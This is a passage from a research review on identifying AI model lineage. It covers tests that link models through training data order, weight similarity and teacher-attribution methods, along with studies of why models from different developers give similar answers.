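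Sometimes Alice has only text Bob has published. Kuditipudi's team tried two methods for this case. One counts how many short word sequences in Bob's text also appear in each batch of Alice's training data, then checks whether later batches have more matches. This method needs a lot of text. For a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens, 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.002 with 6.4 million.

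In the other method, Alice goes back to a late checkpoint and repeats the end of her training several times, with the data in a different order each time. She checks whether Bob's text is more probable under her original model than under these copies. For very small models trained on children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. For three existing versions of OLMo 2 7B that differed only in the data order of their final training phase, the median p-value with 640 tokens was 0.0014, but results varied widely. These p-values are approximate, and Bob can weaken the evidence by fine-tuning the model before he generates text.

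Other work finds traces of a run's random choices in finished models. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that an untrained network already prefers some tokens to others, and that a statistical test could still detect these preferences after training on about 10 billion tokens. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier could tell which model wrote a text, even when the models differed only in random seed. But the models became more alike as they trained longer on the same data, so such traces may be faint in the text of a fully trained model.

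### How a similarity score linked two separate Pythia models

Kuditipudi and colleagues also show how a test that compares only outputs can fail. They applied a method proposed by Nikolic and colleagues to Pythia 1.4B. The method measures how often two models choose the same tokens and compares the result with scores from a set of reference models.

| Model compared with Pythia 1.4B | Similarity |
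|---|---|
| Ten models from other families | 0.49 to 0.65 |
| One fine-tuned version of Pythia 1.4B | 0.77 |
| Another fine-tuned version | 0.82 |
| Pythia 1.4B-deduped, trained separately | 0.80 |

The separately trained model scored higher than one of the real descendants, so no cut-off could have classified all three correctly. Compared with the ten reference models, its score had a p-value of about 0.00001, which would wrongly count as strong evidence of ancestry.

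The method gave the wrong result because its reference models came from other families. The two Pythia models were trained on almost the same corpus, the Pile with and without duplicate documents, so the score was correct in showing a similarity between them. The prompts also came from the Pile, which probably made the two models look more alike than ordinary questions would have. The data-order test found no link between either model and the other's training order, with p-values of 0.15 and 0.96.

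### A student with its own starting weights

Zhu and colleagues explicitly count a student model as independent of its teacher if it starts from its own random weights. The relabelling test would therefore give such a student the same range of p-values as a model that had never seen the teacher's text.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, checked this with another weight test. They multiplied the weight matrices that lead into and out of each layer, removed the part of the product that even separately trained models share, and compared the results between models. On a scale where identical models score 1, the descendants of small GPT-2-style models scored at least 0.855. Unrelated models averaged 0.003, and three students trained from fresh weights on a teacher's predictions averaged 0.002. The students agreed with their teachers' top choice of next token slightly more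 often than unrelated models did, but their weights were no more similar to their teachers' weights than those of unrelated models.

The data-order test is different because a student trained on the teacher's text does depend on Alice's run. The order of her data affected the teacher, which wrote the text the student learned from. The text-only experiments show that a model's writing contains traces of its data order, so a student could in principle pick them up, but Kuditipudi and colleagues did not test this. A very small p-value would be good evidence of a connection to Alice's run, but it would not show whether the connection came through weights or text. A large p-value would be little evidence against a connection, since the traces are hard to detect even in the teacher's own writing.

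| Test | What the investigator needs | Result for a student with its own starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Both models' weights, same design | No link |
| Matching | Both models' weights, designs may differ | Untested for students that learn from text |
| Thakur and Khoury's score | Both models' weights, same depth and width | No link in three students |
| Data order, with queries | Alice's ordered data, access to Bob's model | Untested, a link is possible |
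| Data order, from text | Alice's ordered data and Bob's text, plus repeated training for one method | Untested, a link is possible |

A test that rules out shared weights therefore does not rule out inheritance through text. A weight test could identify Llama as an ancestor of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but it would not show that the model was also trained on text that R1 generated.

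## Tests that name a teacher from a model's outputs

A student that learned only from another model's text has its own weights, so an investigator who suspects a particular teacher has to work from what the models write. Investigators usually collect answers from a candidate pool, the set of possible teachers, and find the candidate that the student resembles most. But models resemble each other for many reasons, so *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how the student has changed since a reference checkpoint, an earlier version of the same model. One of the authors works at OpenAI, whose models are among the candidate teachers.

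### What the student gained since an earlier version

Suppose a developer released a model R and later a model S from the same line. The investigator gives the same prompts to every candidate teacher, then calculates how probable each answer is under R and under S. Let $\ell_M(x,y)$ be the average of $-\log P$ over the tokens of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with the probabilities taken from model $M$. A lower value means that the model finds the answer easier to predict. Over $N$ prompts, candidate $k$ gets the score

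$$f_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ell_R(x_i, y_{ik}) - \ell_S(x_i, y_{ik})\right]$$

where $y_{ik}$ is the candidate's answer to prompt $i$. Here is an example with made-up numbers.

| Candidate | $\ell_R$ (reference) | $\ell_S$ (student) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The student has moved much further towards A than towards B. A score of 0.50 means that the student gives A's tokens, on geometric average, about 1.65 times ($e^{0.5}$) the probability that the reference did. B's answers are easier to predict than A's for both the student and the reference, perhaps because B's sentences are short and plain.

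Rawat's team fine-tuned small open models, each on 1,000 answers from one of three teachers (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-8B or OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B), and kept the 19 students whose maths had improved. The candidates were these three teachers and a decoy, Gemma 3 27B. On prompts the students had not trained on, the method ranked the right teacher first for all 19. Without the reference, the student's probabilities ranked the right teacher first for none of the 12 students of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B.

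The method also ranked DeepSeek's R1 first among ten candidate teachers for seven released models whose teacher is publicly known to be R1. Six were DeepSeek's own distillations, and other researchers trained the seventh, s1.1-32B, on R1's answers. The team got this result without knowing the prompts DeepSeek had used.

These results depend on access to the teacher's reasoning. R1's responses to the test prompts, including its reasoning, averaged between 3,600 and 5,100 words, of which the final answer took up fewer than 300. When the team scored only the final answers, R1 did not come first for any of the seven models. OpenAI's o1 and o3 show users only a summary of their reasoning, so the method puts them at a disadvantage when R1 is also a candidate.

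Unusual instructions to the teacher can also make the method fail. In one experiment, the teacher, Llama, wrote its answers in a special format that the investigator did not know about, and the method correctly identified Llama for only two of four students. This rose to three of four when the team first gave each candidate teacher some of the student's answers to imitate.

### Deciding whether the teacher is in the pool

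A ranking always puts some model first, even if the real teacher is not in the pool. Rawat and colleagues therefore calculate the margin between the two highest scores, $\delta = f_{(1)} - f_{(2)}$, and conclude that the top-ranked model was the teacher if the margin exceeds a threshold. In the example above, the margin is 0.40.

They chose the threshold using 76 test cases. Each of the 19 students was tested on two sets of prompts, and for each set, once with its teacher in the pool and once without. A threshold of 0.067 gave the right answer in 65 cases (85.5%). On 28 cases built the same way from the seven released models, the same threshold was right in only 15 (53.6%), compared with 14 for always answering "yes".

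Margins differ from teacher to teacher, so no single threshold worked for all of them. When the team set the threshold for each released model using the other six, which all had R1 as their teacher, accuracy rose to 26 out of 28. But an investigator may have no confirmed students of the suspected teacher to calibrate on.

The team simulated that situation by leaving out all the students of one teacher when setting the threshold. A full detection also required the margin to be statistically significant and to favor the same candidate on both sets of prompts. Even so, when the real teacher was missing from the pool, the test wrongly named another model for 5 of the 19 students. It made no such errors when the calibration data included other students of the same teacher. With either kind of calibration, the test detected all 12 students of the two reasoning models but only 1 of Llama's 7.

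The p-values in the paper do not rule out this kind of error. For all 19 students, the p-value for the right teacher coming first was below $10^{-70}$. In a test based on the randomness of a training run, p-values this small would rule out independent training. This test instead treats the prompts as the random sample, so a tiny p-value means that the same candidate would very probably come first on other prompts too, but it does not show why that candidate comes first.

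The team made every negative case by removing the student's real teacher from the pool. The error rates therefore measure how often the test names the wrong teacher for a distilled model, not how often it names a teacher for a model that never had one.

### QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three cases in which nobody outside the companies knows the answer. They report which candidates ranked highest but not a result from the margin test.

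QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, is the best of the three cases because its preview version is a close reference. Alibaba released the preview in November 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the final QwQ-32B followed in March 2025. R1 ranked first on both sets of prompts, well ahead of the next candidate. The team says this raises the possibility that Alibaba trained QwQ-32B on R1's outputs.

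The dates fit, and the result does show that QwQ-32B assigns more probability to R1-like text than the preview did, relative to the text of other candidates. But distillation is not the only thing that could have happened in those four months. The score can be written roughly as a sum:

$$f_k \approx d_k + r_k + w_k$$

Here $d_k$ is the effect of training on candidate $k$'s answers, $r_k$ is the effect of reinforcement learning since the reference, and $w_k$ is the effect of newer web text and public datasets. Subtracting the reference removes whatever the two versions had in common, and comparing candidates removes anything that raised all their scores equally. Neither step removes an $r_k$ or $w_k$ that is larger for one candidate than for the others.

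Reinforcement learning could easily have such an effect. If it trained QwQ-32B to reason at greater length and check its own work more often, the model would predict text of that kind better, whoever wrote it. The team had excluded the QwQ preview from the pool, which left R1 with the longest responses. They averaged about 5,100 words on one set of prompts, compared with 2,800 for the next candidate, Claude Opus 4.5. The team cut every response to 2,048 tokens, but this does not remove differences in style. R1's answers had also been circulating on the web for up to two months, so $w_k$ could have favoured R1.

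A good control for this case would be a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, scored against its own earlier checkpoint. If R1 ranked first for that model too, R1's first place for QwQ-32B would be weak evidence of distillation. The study has no such control. Its only models without a suspected teacher are nine non-reasoning Llama and Gemma models, which the team used for a different test.

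The other test looks for a habit of o1 and o3, which use unusual characters such as typographic bullets more often than other models. The team made a copy of each o1 answer with plain codes in place of these characters, then measured how much more the student had gained on the original than on the copy.

| Model tested | Advantage of the original characters |
|---|---|
| Four students trained on o1's answers | 0.057 to 0.073 |
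| Nine Llama and Gemma controls | −0.073 to 0.037 |
| DeepSeek-R1, compared with an older DeepSeek base model | 0.937 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, compared with GPT-2 XL | 0.831 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, compared with GPT-OSS-20B | 0.321 |

R1's figure is about 13 times that of the strongest known student of o1. Those students were trained on only 1,000 answers, so training on far more of o1's text might explain the difference. But the figure also depends heavily on the reference model. Changing the reference cut GPT-OSS-120B's figure by more than half, and the references for R1 and GPT-OSS were mostly old or very different models. Three of the Gemma controls also had small but statistically significant advantages, although the team had no reason to think those models had learned from o1.

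The team's own experiments give a reason to doubt the R1 and GPT-OSS rankings. When the team tested instruction-tuned Llama students of GPT-OSS-120B with a base model as the reference, accuracy fell from 100% to zero, probably because the score then included everything the students had learned in instruction tuning. The reference for R1 was also a base model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, and o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top against it. All of R1's reasoning training came after that reference, so high scores for reasoning models are unsurprising.

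No earlier model in the same family as GPT-OSS was available, so the team mainly used GPT-2 XL, a much older OpenAI model. R1 and the QwQ preview, both from Chinese competitors of OpenAI, ranked highest as possible teachers. The team calls the case "highly uncertain" and does not conclude that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS on the outputs of either model. It notes that both models may have been influenced by o1, which could also have taught GPT-OSS, and that o1 may rank low only because its full reasoning is hidden.

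The paper is less consistent about the three cases as a group. Its abstract says the method yields new evidence about possible distillation involving QwQ, R1 and GPT-OSS, but the section on these models calls the results preliminary and says they cannot support definite conclusions. The section's description is more accurate. The evidence on QwQ-32B justifies asking Alibaba about its training data, but the references for the other two models are too poor to justify even that.

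### Building a comparison group without the teacher

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, addressed the missing control more directly by training the comparison models themselves. They fine-tuned 50 copies of a small Llama model on a Qwen teacher's reasoning, and another 50 on reference answers to the same questions. Both groups used the same training settings, so they differed only in the answers they learned from.

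For each question, they measured how probable the teacher's reasoning was under every model. They then calculated how much better a suspect's value fitted the first group than the second, and added up this evidence over 500 questions. The p-value depends on how many of the 50 models without the teacher scored at least as high as the suspect:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{models without the teacher that score as high}\}}{50 + 1}$$

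The smallest possible value is 1/51, or about 0.02. All the distilled suspects reached it, and the test flagged none of the others. The test had to combine evidence across questions, because a single question separated the groups only slightly better than guessing.

This p-value estimates how often a model that never saw the teacher's text would match it so closely, which is more useful than knowing whether the ranking would hold on other prompts. But the comparison group had learned from reference answers. A student of another reasoning model might also score higher than that group, and the study did not test one. As with the inheritance effect, the result depends on what the investigator substitutes for the teacher.

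The test also requires the investigator to know some of the questions the suspect trained on, for example from the teacher's access logs, and to train the comparison models in the same way as the suspect. Both are hard when the suspect is another company's released model.

### Grammatical profiles

Investigators often have no earlier checkpoint and no access to probabilities, and the developer may have trained the model further since the distillation. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCOUT, a method for this situation that needs only text from the suspected student and the candidate teachers.

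SCOUT compares the grammar of the models' outputs and ignores most of the content. A program labels each word with its part of speech, so that "let me think" becomes verb, pronoun, verb. Qwen3-8B uses this pattern very often. GPT-OSS-120B tends to leave out subjects and articles, as in "Need third", and Llama 3.3 70B divides its answers under headings such as "Step 2".

1. For every response, count each run of three to five consecutive labels in the first 2,000 characters.
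2. Average the counts for each candidate over about 200 prompts. This average is the candidate's grammatical profile.
3. Discard the 15% of patterns whose frequency varies least between candidates.
4. Measure the distance between the student's responses and each profile.
5. Adjust the distance for how close the other candidates are to the same profile.

The last step is necessary because some candidates write in such an ordinary style that nearly every model is close to them. Let $D(S,k)$ be the student's average distance from candidate $k$'s profile, $\bar{D}_k$ the average distance of the other candidates from it, and $\sigma_k$ the spread of those candidates' distances. The calibrated score is

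$$Z_k = \frac{D(S,k) - \bar{D}_k}{\sigma_k}$$

and the lowest score wins. With made-up numbers:

| Candidate | Student's distance | Other candidates' average | Spread | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −2.0 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.06 | −0.5 |

The student is nearer to B than to A, but so are the other models. Its closeness to A is much more unusual, so SCOUT names A as the teacher, with a gap of 1.5. If the gap is below a threshold, SCOUT names no teacher.

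Jang's team tested SCOUT on 12 public models that other groups had made by further training two of DeepSeek's small R1 distillations. Ten of the 12 had received no more R1 text after the original distillation. SCOUT ranked R1 first among ten candidate teachers for all 12 models, on two sets of maths prompts and two sets of conversation prompts. On the conversation prompts, the same distances without calibration identified R1 for at most two of the 12.

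This is good evidence that a teacher's grammatical habits can survive later reinforcement learning. But SCOUT could not abstain in this test, so it had to name one of the ten candidates. The team also tested the two models from which DeepSeek had made its distillations. SCOUT correctly did not name R1 for either, but it had to name another candidate instead.

Jang's team used the same 12 models to show that the results of Rawat and colleagues' method depend on the choice of reference. When the references were the models from before distillation, the method also identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 on maths prompts. It identified R1 for only three when the references were the distilled models, because they had already absorbed R1's influence and the subtraction removed most of it.

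In a separate experiment, SCOUT could abstain. The team trained its own small students the way Rawat's team had, added a second group trained on conversation data, and ran both methods on all the students.

| Method | Prompts | Teacher found when in the pool | Wrong model named when teacher removed | The same, with the teacher unseen in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | Maths | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
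| SCOUT | Conversation | 15 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Rawat and colleagues' method | Maths | 11 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| Rawat and colleagues' method | Conversation | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 | 12 of 19 |

The zeros depend on the settings. When the team discarded 25% of the patterns instead of 15%, SCOUT named a wrong model for 13 of the 19 maths students, and for all 19 when the calibration data did not include their teacher. At 10% and 50%, it made no such errors on maths. The team fixed the setting at 15% for all its main results, but an investigator with a different pool would not know in advance which settings would avoid these errors.

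The contents of the pool matter even more. SCOUT initially chose R1 for all seven models that had learned from R1. When the other six models were added to the pool for each test, SCOUT ranked R1 first for only one of the seven. Rawat and colleagues' method, with the right reference, still chose R1 for six. So the same text can make a model look like a student of R1 in one pool and a student of R1's students in another.

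A later teacher can also hide an earlier one. Jang and colleagues retrained students of one teacher on another teacher's answers. After 15% of this second round, SCOUT named the new teacher in 33 of 36 cases. In a separate set of 18 students, the team removed the second teacher from the candidate pool at the end of the second round and looked for the first. SCOUT found it for six, as expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates. Abstention therefore means that the current text supports no candidate, but the model may still have had a teacher.

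The team also proved a limit on every method of this kind. Suppose that two possible training histories are equally likely beforehand, and let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the distributions of outputs they produce. Anyone who sees only the outputs can identify the right history with an accuracy of at most

$$\frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_1, P_2)}{2}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. One of the histories could be distillation and the other convergence. If they led to the same behaviour, no analysis of that behaviour could do better than a coin toss.

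### Habits in the use of tools

Models that work as agents have habits in how they use tools as well as in their wording. A tool might be a program that looks up a booking or cancels a flight. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on customer-service tasks and separated the tool calls that a task requires from optional ones.

An agent that cancels a flight has to call the cancellation tool, so two agents that both call it are no more likely to be related. Some agents also look up the booking first to double-check. This step isn't necessary for success, so sharing it is better evidence of a common origin, for the same reason that biologists give more weight to similarities that have no use. Yang's team classed a tool as required if every model that completed the task had used it, and as optional if only some had. Two models agree on an optional tool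 if both use it or both skip it.

In one comparison, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 82.5% of all tools but on only 66.7% of the optional ones. Claude Opus 4.1, from the same company as Sonnet, agreed with it on 87.5% in both cases. Including the required tools had therefore hidden most of the difference between a related model and an apparently unrelated one.

The team then measured how closely models matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the full set of tasks. It compared their use of optional tools, how they fed one tool's result into another, and their wording, which a judge model rated from 1 to 5.

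| Model | Optional tools | Reuse of results | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2, reasoning version | 82.6% | 94.7% | 3.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81.0% | 93.7% | 3.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.4% | 88.7% | 3.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.3% | 85.0% | 3.05 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 87.7% | 2.70 |
| Kimi-K2, standard version | 70.2% | 90.4% | 3.46 |

Moonshot AI's reasoning version of Kimi-K2 matched Claude Sonnet more closely than Anthropic's own Opus did on two of the three measures. Yang and colleagues interpret this as "directional behavioral inheritance", but several of their other results make that interpretation doubtful.

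The standard version of Kimi-K2 agreed with Claude on fewer optional tools than GPT-5 did. If Kimi-K2 has a Claude-like habit of double-checking, that habit must depend on something that differs between its two versions. The team argues for a direction of inheritance because the reasoning version was closer to Claude than to GPT-5, by 5.8 percentage points on the combined score for tool use. But every model in that comparison was closer to Claude, DeepSeek-R1 by 7.7 points, so GPT-5 may simply be unusual.

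The results also depended on whether the agents succeeded. On tasks both models completed, the reasoning version of Kimi-K2 agreed with Claude on 66% of optional tools, while GPT-5 agreed with Claude on 20%. On tasks both models failed, Kimi-K2 agreed with GPT-5 slightly more often than with Claude (39% versus 36%).

Yang's team tested their measures on a case where the teacher was known. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on 200 of Claude's task records, then compared it with Claude and with DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs were not used in this fine-tuning.

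| Measure | Similarity to Claude, before and after | Similarity to R1, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Optional tools | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.58 → 0.41 |
| Order of tool calls | 0.50 → 0.58 | 0.63 → 0.49 |
| Reuse of results | 0.73 → 0.99 | 0.71 → 0.87 |
| Average of these three | 0.59 → 0.72 | 0.64 → 0.59 |
| Wording, from 1 to 5 | 2.03 → 3.39 | 2.00 → 2.81 |

The average moved towards the teacher and away from R1, which supports the combined score. But the student's reuse of results and wording became more like R1's too, although it had seen none of R1's records. Part of the similarity on those two measures must therefore come from learning to do the task well. These two measures are also among those on which Kimi-K2 most resembles Claude.

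This experiment also measured a change in similarity, whereas the finding about Kimi-K2 concerns similarity at one time. Before the fine-tuning, the Qwen model was closer to R1 than to Claude, so its level of similarity alone would have suggested the wrong teacher. The team couldn't measure a change for Kimi-K2 because it had no version from before the suspected distillation.

The software around an agent can change the agent's habits more than distillation did in this study. In a test with 14 tasks, GPT-5 and Claude agreed on 21% of optional tools. When both ran in OpenHands, a framework that tells agents to combine actions and use efficient tools, agreement rose to 76%. Training on Claude's records had raised the Qwen student's agreement with Claude by only 5 points. All models in the main study ran in the same minimal framework, but a developer who trains a model on instructions like those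 in OpenHands could produce similar habits without using Claude's outputs.

### What a positive verdict supports

A positive verdict means that one candidate was closer to the student than the others in the pool, by more than a chosen threshold. How strong this evidence is depends on the test's error rates. With a teacher that was not used in calibration, Rawat and colleagues detected 13 of 19 students when the teacher was in the pool and named a wrong model for 5 of 19 when it was not. A positive verdict is therefore 2.6 times as likely when the teacher is in the pool as when it is not. An investigator who initially gave a 10% probability that the teacher was in the pool should raise it to about 22%.

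SCOUT made no such errors in 19 cases on the maths students, but with so few cases the true error rate could still be as high as about 15%. With 18 of 19 teachers found, the likelihood ratio could then be as low as 6.5, which would raise a prior probability of one in ten to about 42%. Both calculations assume that the model had a teacher. Nobody has measured these error rates for reasoning models that never had one.

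Even if a test identifies the right teacher, the student's developer may not have used that teacher deliberately. Rawat's team could identify a teacher after a student had trained on only 32 of its answers. That many could enter a fine-tuning dataset by accident, or through a public collection whose creators had used the teacher. The test also assumes a single teacher, while real models may have several. The diffusion model Dream-7B learned from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Jang and colleagues found that its grammar had moved towards both, so a test that identifies only one teacher would miss the other. Nobody yet knows which model these methods would identify if one wrote the training answers and another rewrote them.

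Identifying a teacher also provides little evidence about traits the test didn't measure. If R1 did teach QwQ-32B, the evidence would be the probability of R1's reasoning about maths problems. QwQ-32B's refusals, political answers or taste in jokes could still come from Alibaba's own data. Finding out whether R1 gave QwQ-32B any of these traits would take a teacher-swapping experiment like Google DeepMind's.

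## Similar answers across developers

A test to identify a model's teacher has to account for how similar models are when neither learned from the other. Several surveys have therefore compared released models with no known link. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored how closely pairs of embeddings point in the same direction, with a score of 1 for identical directions.

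Jiang and colleagues report detailed results for 25 models. The average similarity score between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their descriptions of a phone case shared phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching". Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river. The researchers suggest shared data pipelines or AI-written training data as possible causes, but did not test either.

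### Agreement on ideas and on single words

As a baseline, Jiang's team used pairs of answers to different requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Almost any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter baseline in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They took the original answers of 43 models and paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median score of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, so a score of 0.71 between two developers' models is no sign that they had the same idea.

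Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61.2% of pairs in one of Jiang's experiments. Schaeffer's team concludes that some real convergence remains. But the 61.2% comes from pairs of answers by the same model, so the gap is evidence that models repeat themselves and provides little evidence about whether models from different developers give similar answers.

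Counting the ideas is more informative. A river appeared in 90.2% of the metaphors for time from the 43 open-weight models and in 80.5% of those from 15 other models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The models do agree, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but suspected that most of them came from language models.

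Parikh's census asked for one-word answers and counted exact matches, which avoids embeddings. It put 96 prompts to 105 models, eight times each. "Pick a word" produced "serendipity" 46% of the time, and in 28 of the 96 categories one answer made up at least 80% of the responses. For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models with US students surveyed around 2004, before chatbots could have influenced them. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. For example, oak made up 95% of the models' answers for trees and 31% of the students'.

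Word frequency in ordinary text does not explain this similarity. If models chose among the recorded answers in proportion to how common each word is, the leading answer would average 12%, but Parikh found 63%. A shared corpus could still explain it, because a corpus also teaches models which words people give as examples of a tree, and the test counted only how often each word occurs.

Such common answers reveal almost nothing about lineage, and rare answers reveal a little more. In 56 of 93 cases, the model with the most similar rare answers came from the same family, compared with 43 expected from general habits such as avoiding the obvious answer. But none of the 5,460 pairs of models stood out on its own, so this long list of prompts was not enough to identify a particular model's relatives.

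### Shared wrong answers

Kohli's nine judges made many of the same errors, and the same pattern appears in larger surveys. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average agreement | If wrong options were equally likely |
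|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The last column is a weak baseline, because both people and models choose some wrong options more often than others. The team's regression, which estimates how agreement varies with each feature of a pair, is more useful. On HELM, it predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies. Being from the same company adds about 2 percentage points. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rises to about 74%, even when they are from different companies.

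Accurate models can therefore agree without copying, though the regression can't show why they agree. Better models may learn more of the same material. They may also miss only the hardest questions, including some where they agree on the right answer and the answer key is wrong. A third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, showed the same link between accuracy and correlated errors.

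Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave such similar answers that ordinary convergence is an implausible explanation. Of the roughly 3,100 questions that both got wrong (about 22% of the total), they chose the same wrong option on 99.87%, or all but about four. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement linking the two models. Shared weights could explain the match, but so could a mix-up in the leaderboard's data, and the answers alone are not enough to tell which is right.

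### Alike in meaning, different in style

Software can still tell models apart despite this much agreement. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier identified which of five models had written a text with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, show how both can be true. They compared 18 models on 25 measures of content and style. For each measure, they calculated

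$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{within}}}$$

where $D_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between two answers by one model to the same prompt, $D_{\text{between}}$ is the distance between two models' answers to it, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the distance between answers picked at random from all prompts and models. A value of 1 means that two models are as similar as one model is to itself. A value of 0 means that they are no more similar than random answers.

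| Feature | N |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning, from embeddings | 0.91 |
| Meaning, matched sentence by sentence | 0.81 |
| Use of lists | 0.70 |
| Overlapping word sequences | 0.34 |
| Type of opening | 0.12 |
| Type of closing | 0.10 |

The value for overall meaning makes the models' answers look more similar than they are, because the random answers used for comparison are mostly about different topics. On the raw scale, two models' answers were 74% further apart than two answers by one model (0.176 against 0.101). A classifier could use the openings and closings, where the values are low, to tell models apart. In the post about the atoms joke, for instance, o3 followed the joke with an offer to tell another, while Claude and Gemini stopped at the punchline. A classifier that saw only the last line could separate o3 from the other two, although all three told the same joke.

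A model whose answers can be told apart from those of other models may still have inherited traits from one of them. For example, a student model may learn its teacher's ideas, then learn a new way of ending its answers from its own developer's fine-tuning data.

### How similar rewards could make models agree

Reinforcement learning from human preferences can turn a slight taste among raters into a near-certainty. The standard method maximises reward but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and a number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model chooses between jokes A and B, and a share $q$ of raters prefers A. With the usual model of preferences, the trained model's odds are

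$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the probabilities before this training. If 60% of raters prefer A and $\beta$ is 0.1, the last factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that told joke A half the time would then tell it 98% of the time. Another company's model that started at only 20% would reach 94%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proves that such a collapse onto one answer can happen even when the reward represents human preferences perfectly.

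Raters seem to share a systematic preference for familiar text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "typicality bias" and attributes much of the lost variety to it. Developers can also use the same preference data. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) describes a public set of 700,000 comparisons that researchers used to train a series of open reward models, which score answers during training.

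Automated graders can add preferences that people don't have. In the same study, GPT-4 favoured emojis and hyperlinks, while human raters did not. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features of answers correlated with reward models' preferences at +0.36 but with people's at −0.12. Two developers who use such graders could end up with models that share a habit nobody at either company wanted.

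However, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports striking differences between reward models, though those from the same developer or base model tend to be more alike. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models also slightly favour answers written by their own base model. So two companies' reward models may agree because their raters have similar tastes or because both companies built on the same open model.

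### Which stage of training produces the agreement

Comparing a model before and after each training stage gives better evidence than comparing finished models. Qiu and colleagues did this for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have different base models. After supervised fine-tuning, the average embedding distance between their answers was 0.252. It fell to 0.172 after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and to 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, the openings and closings of the answers became more different.

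Preference training brought two models' answers closer in meaning. But Ai2 made both models, so similar preference data could be responsible as well as the objective. Comparing training stages can't separate these effects because the examples and the objective changed together. An experiment could isolate the objective's effect by training two unrelated base models on the same prompts, once with a shared reward and once with different rewards.

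For one-word answers, Parikh found that most of the shift toward popular answers happened during supervised fine-tuning. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B gave the 105 models' most popular answer 23% of the time. This rose to 54% after supervised fine-tuning and changed little over the next two training stages, to 58% and then 57%. By contrast, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that traces the loss of variety to DPO. The studies measured different things, and a base model's low score partly reflects its difficulty in answering at all.

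To get around that difficulty, Parikh also checked which of about six popular answers had the highest probability under each base model. That answer was the overall favourite in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning did not raise this share, so the preferences were mostly present before fine-tuning.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this by changing the fine-tuning data. They trained a Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about unrelated subjects. The model still developed favourite comparisons for four of five test topics. They then added one metaphor per topic to the data.

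| Comparison in the added metaphor | How often the trained model used it |
|---|---|
| The model's existing favourite | 48 to 92% |
| Its sixth most frequent choice | 1 to 12% |
| A food, such as time as a sandwich | Never took hold |

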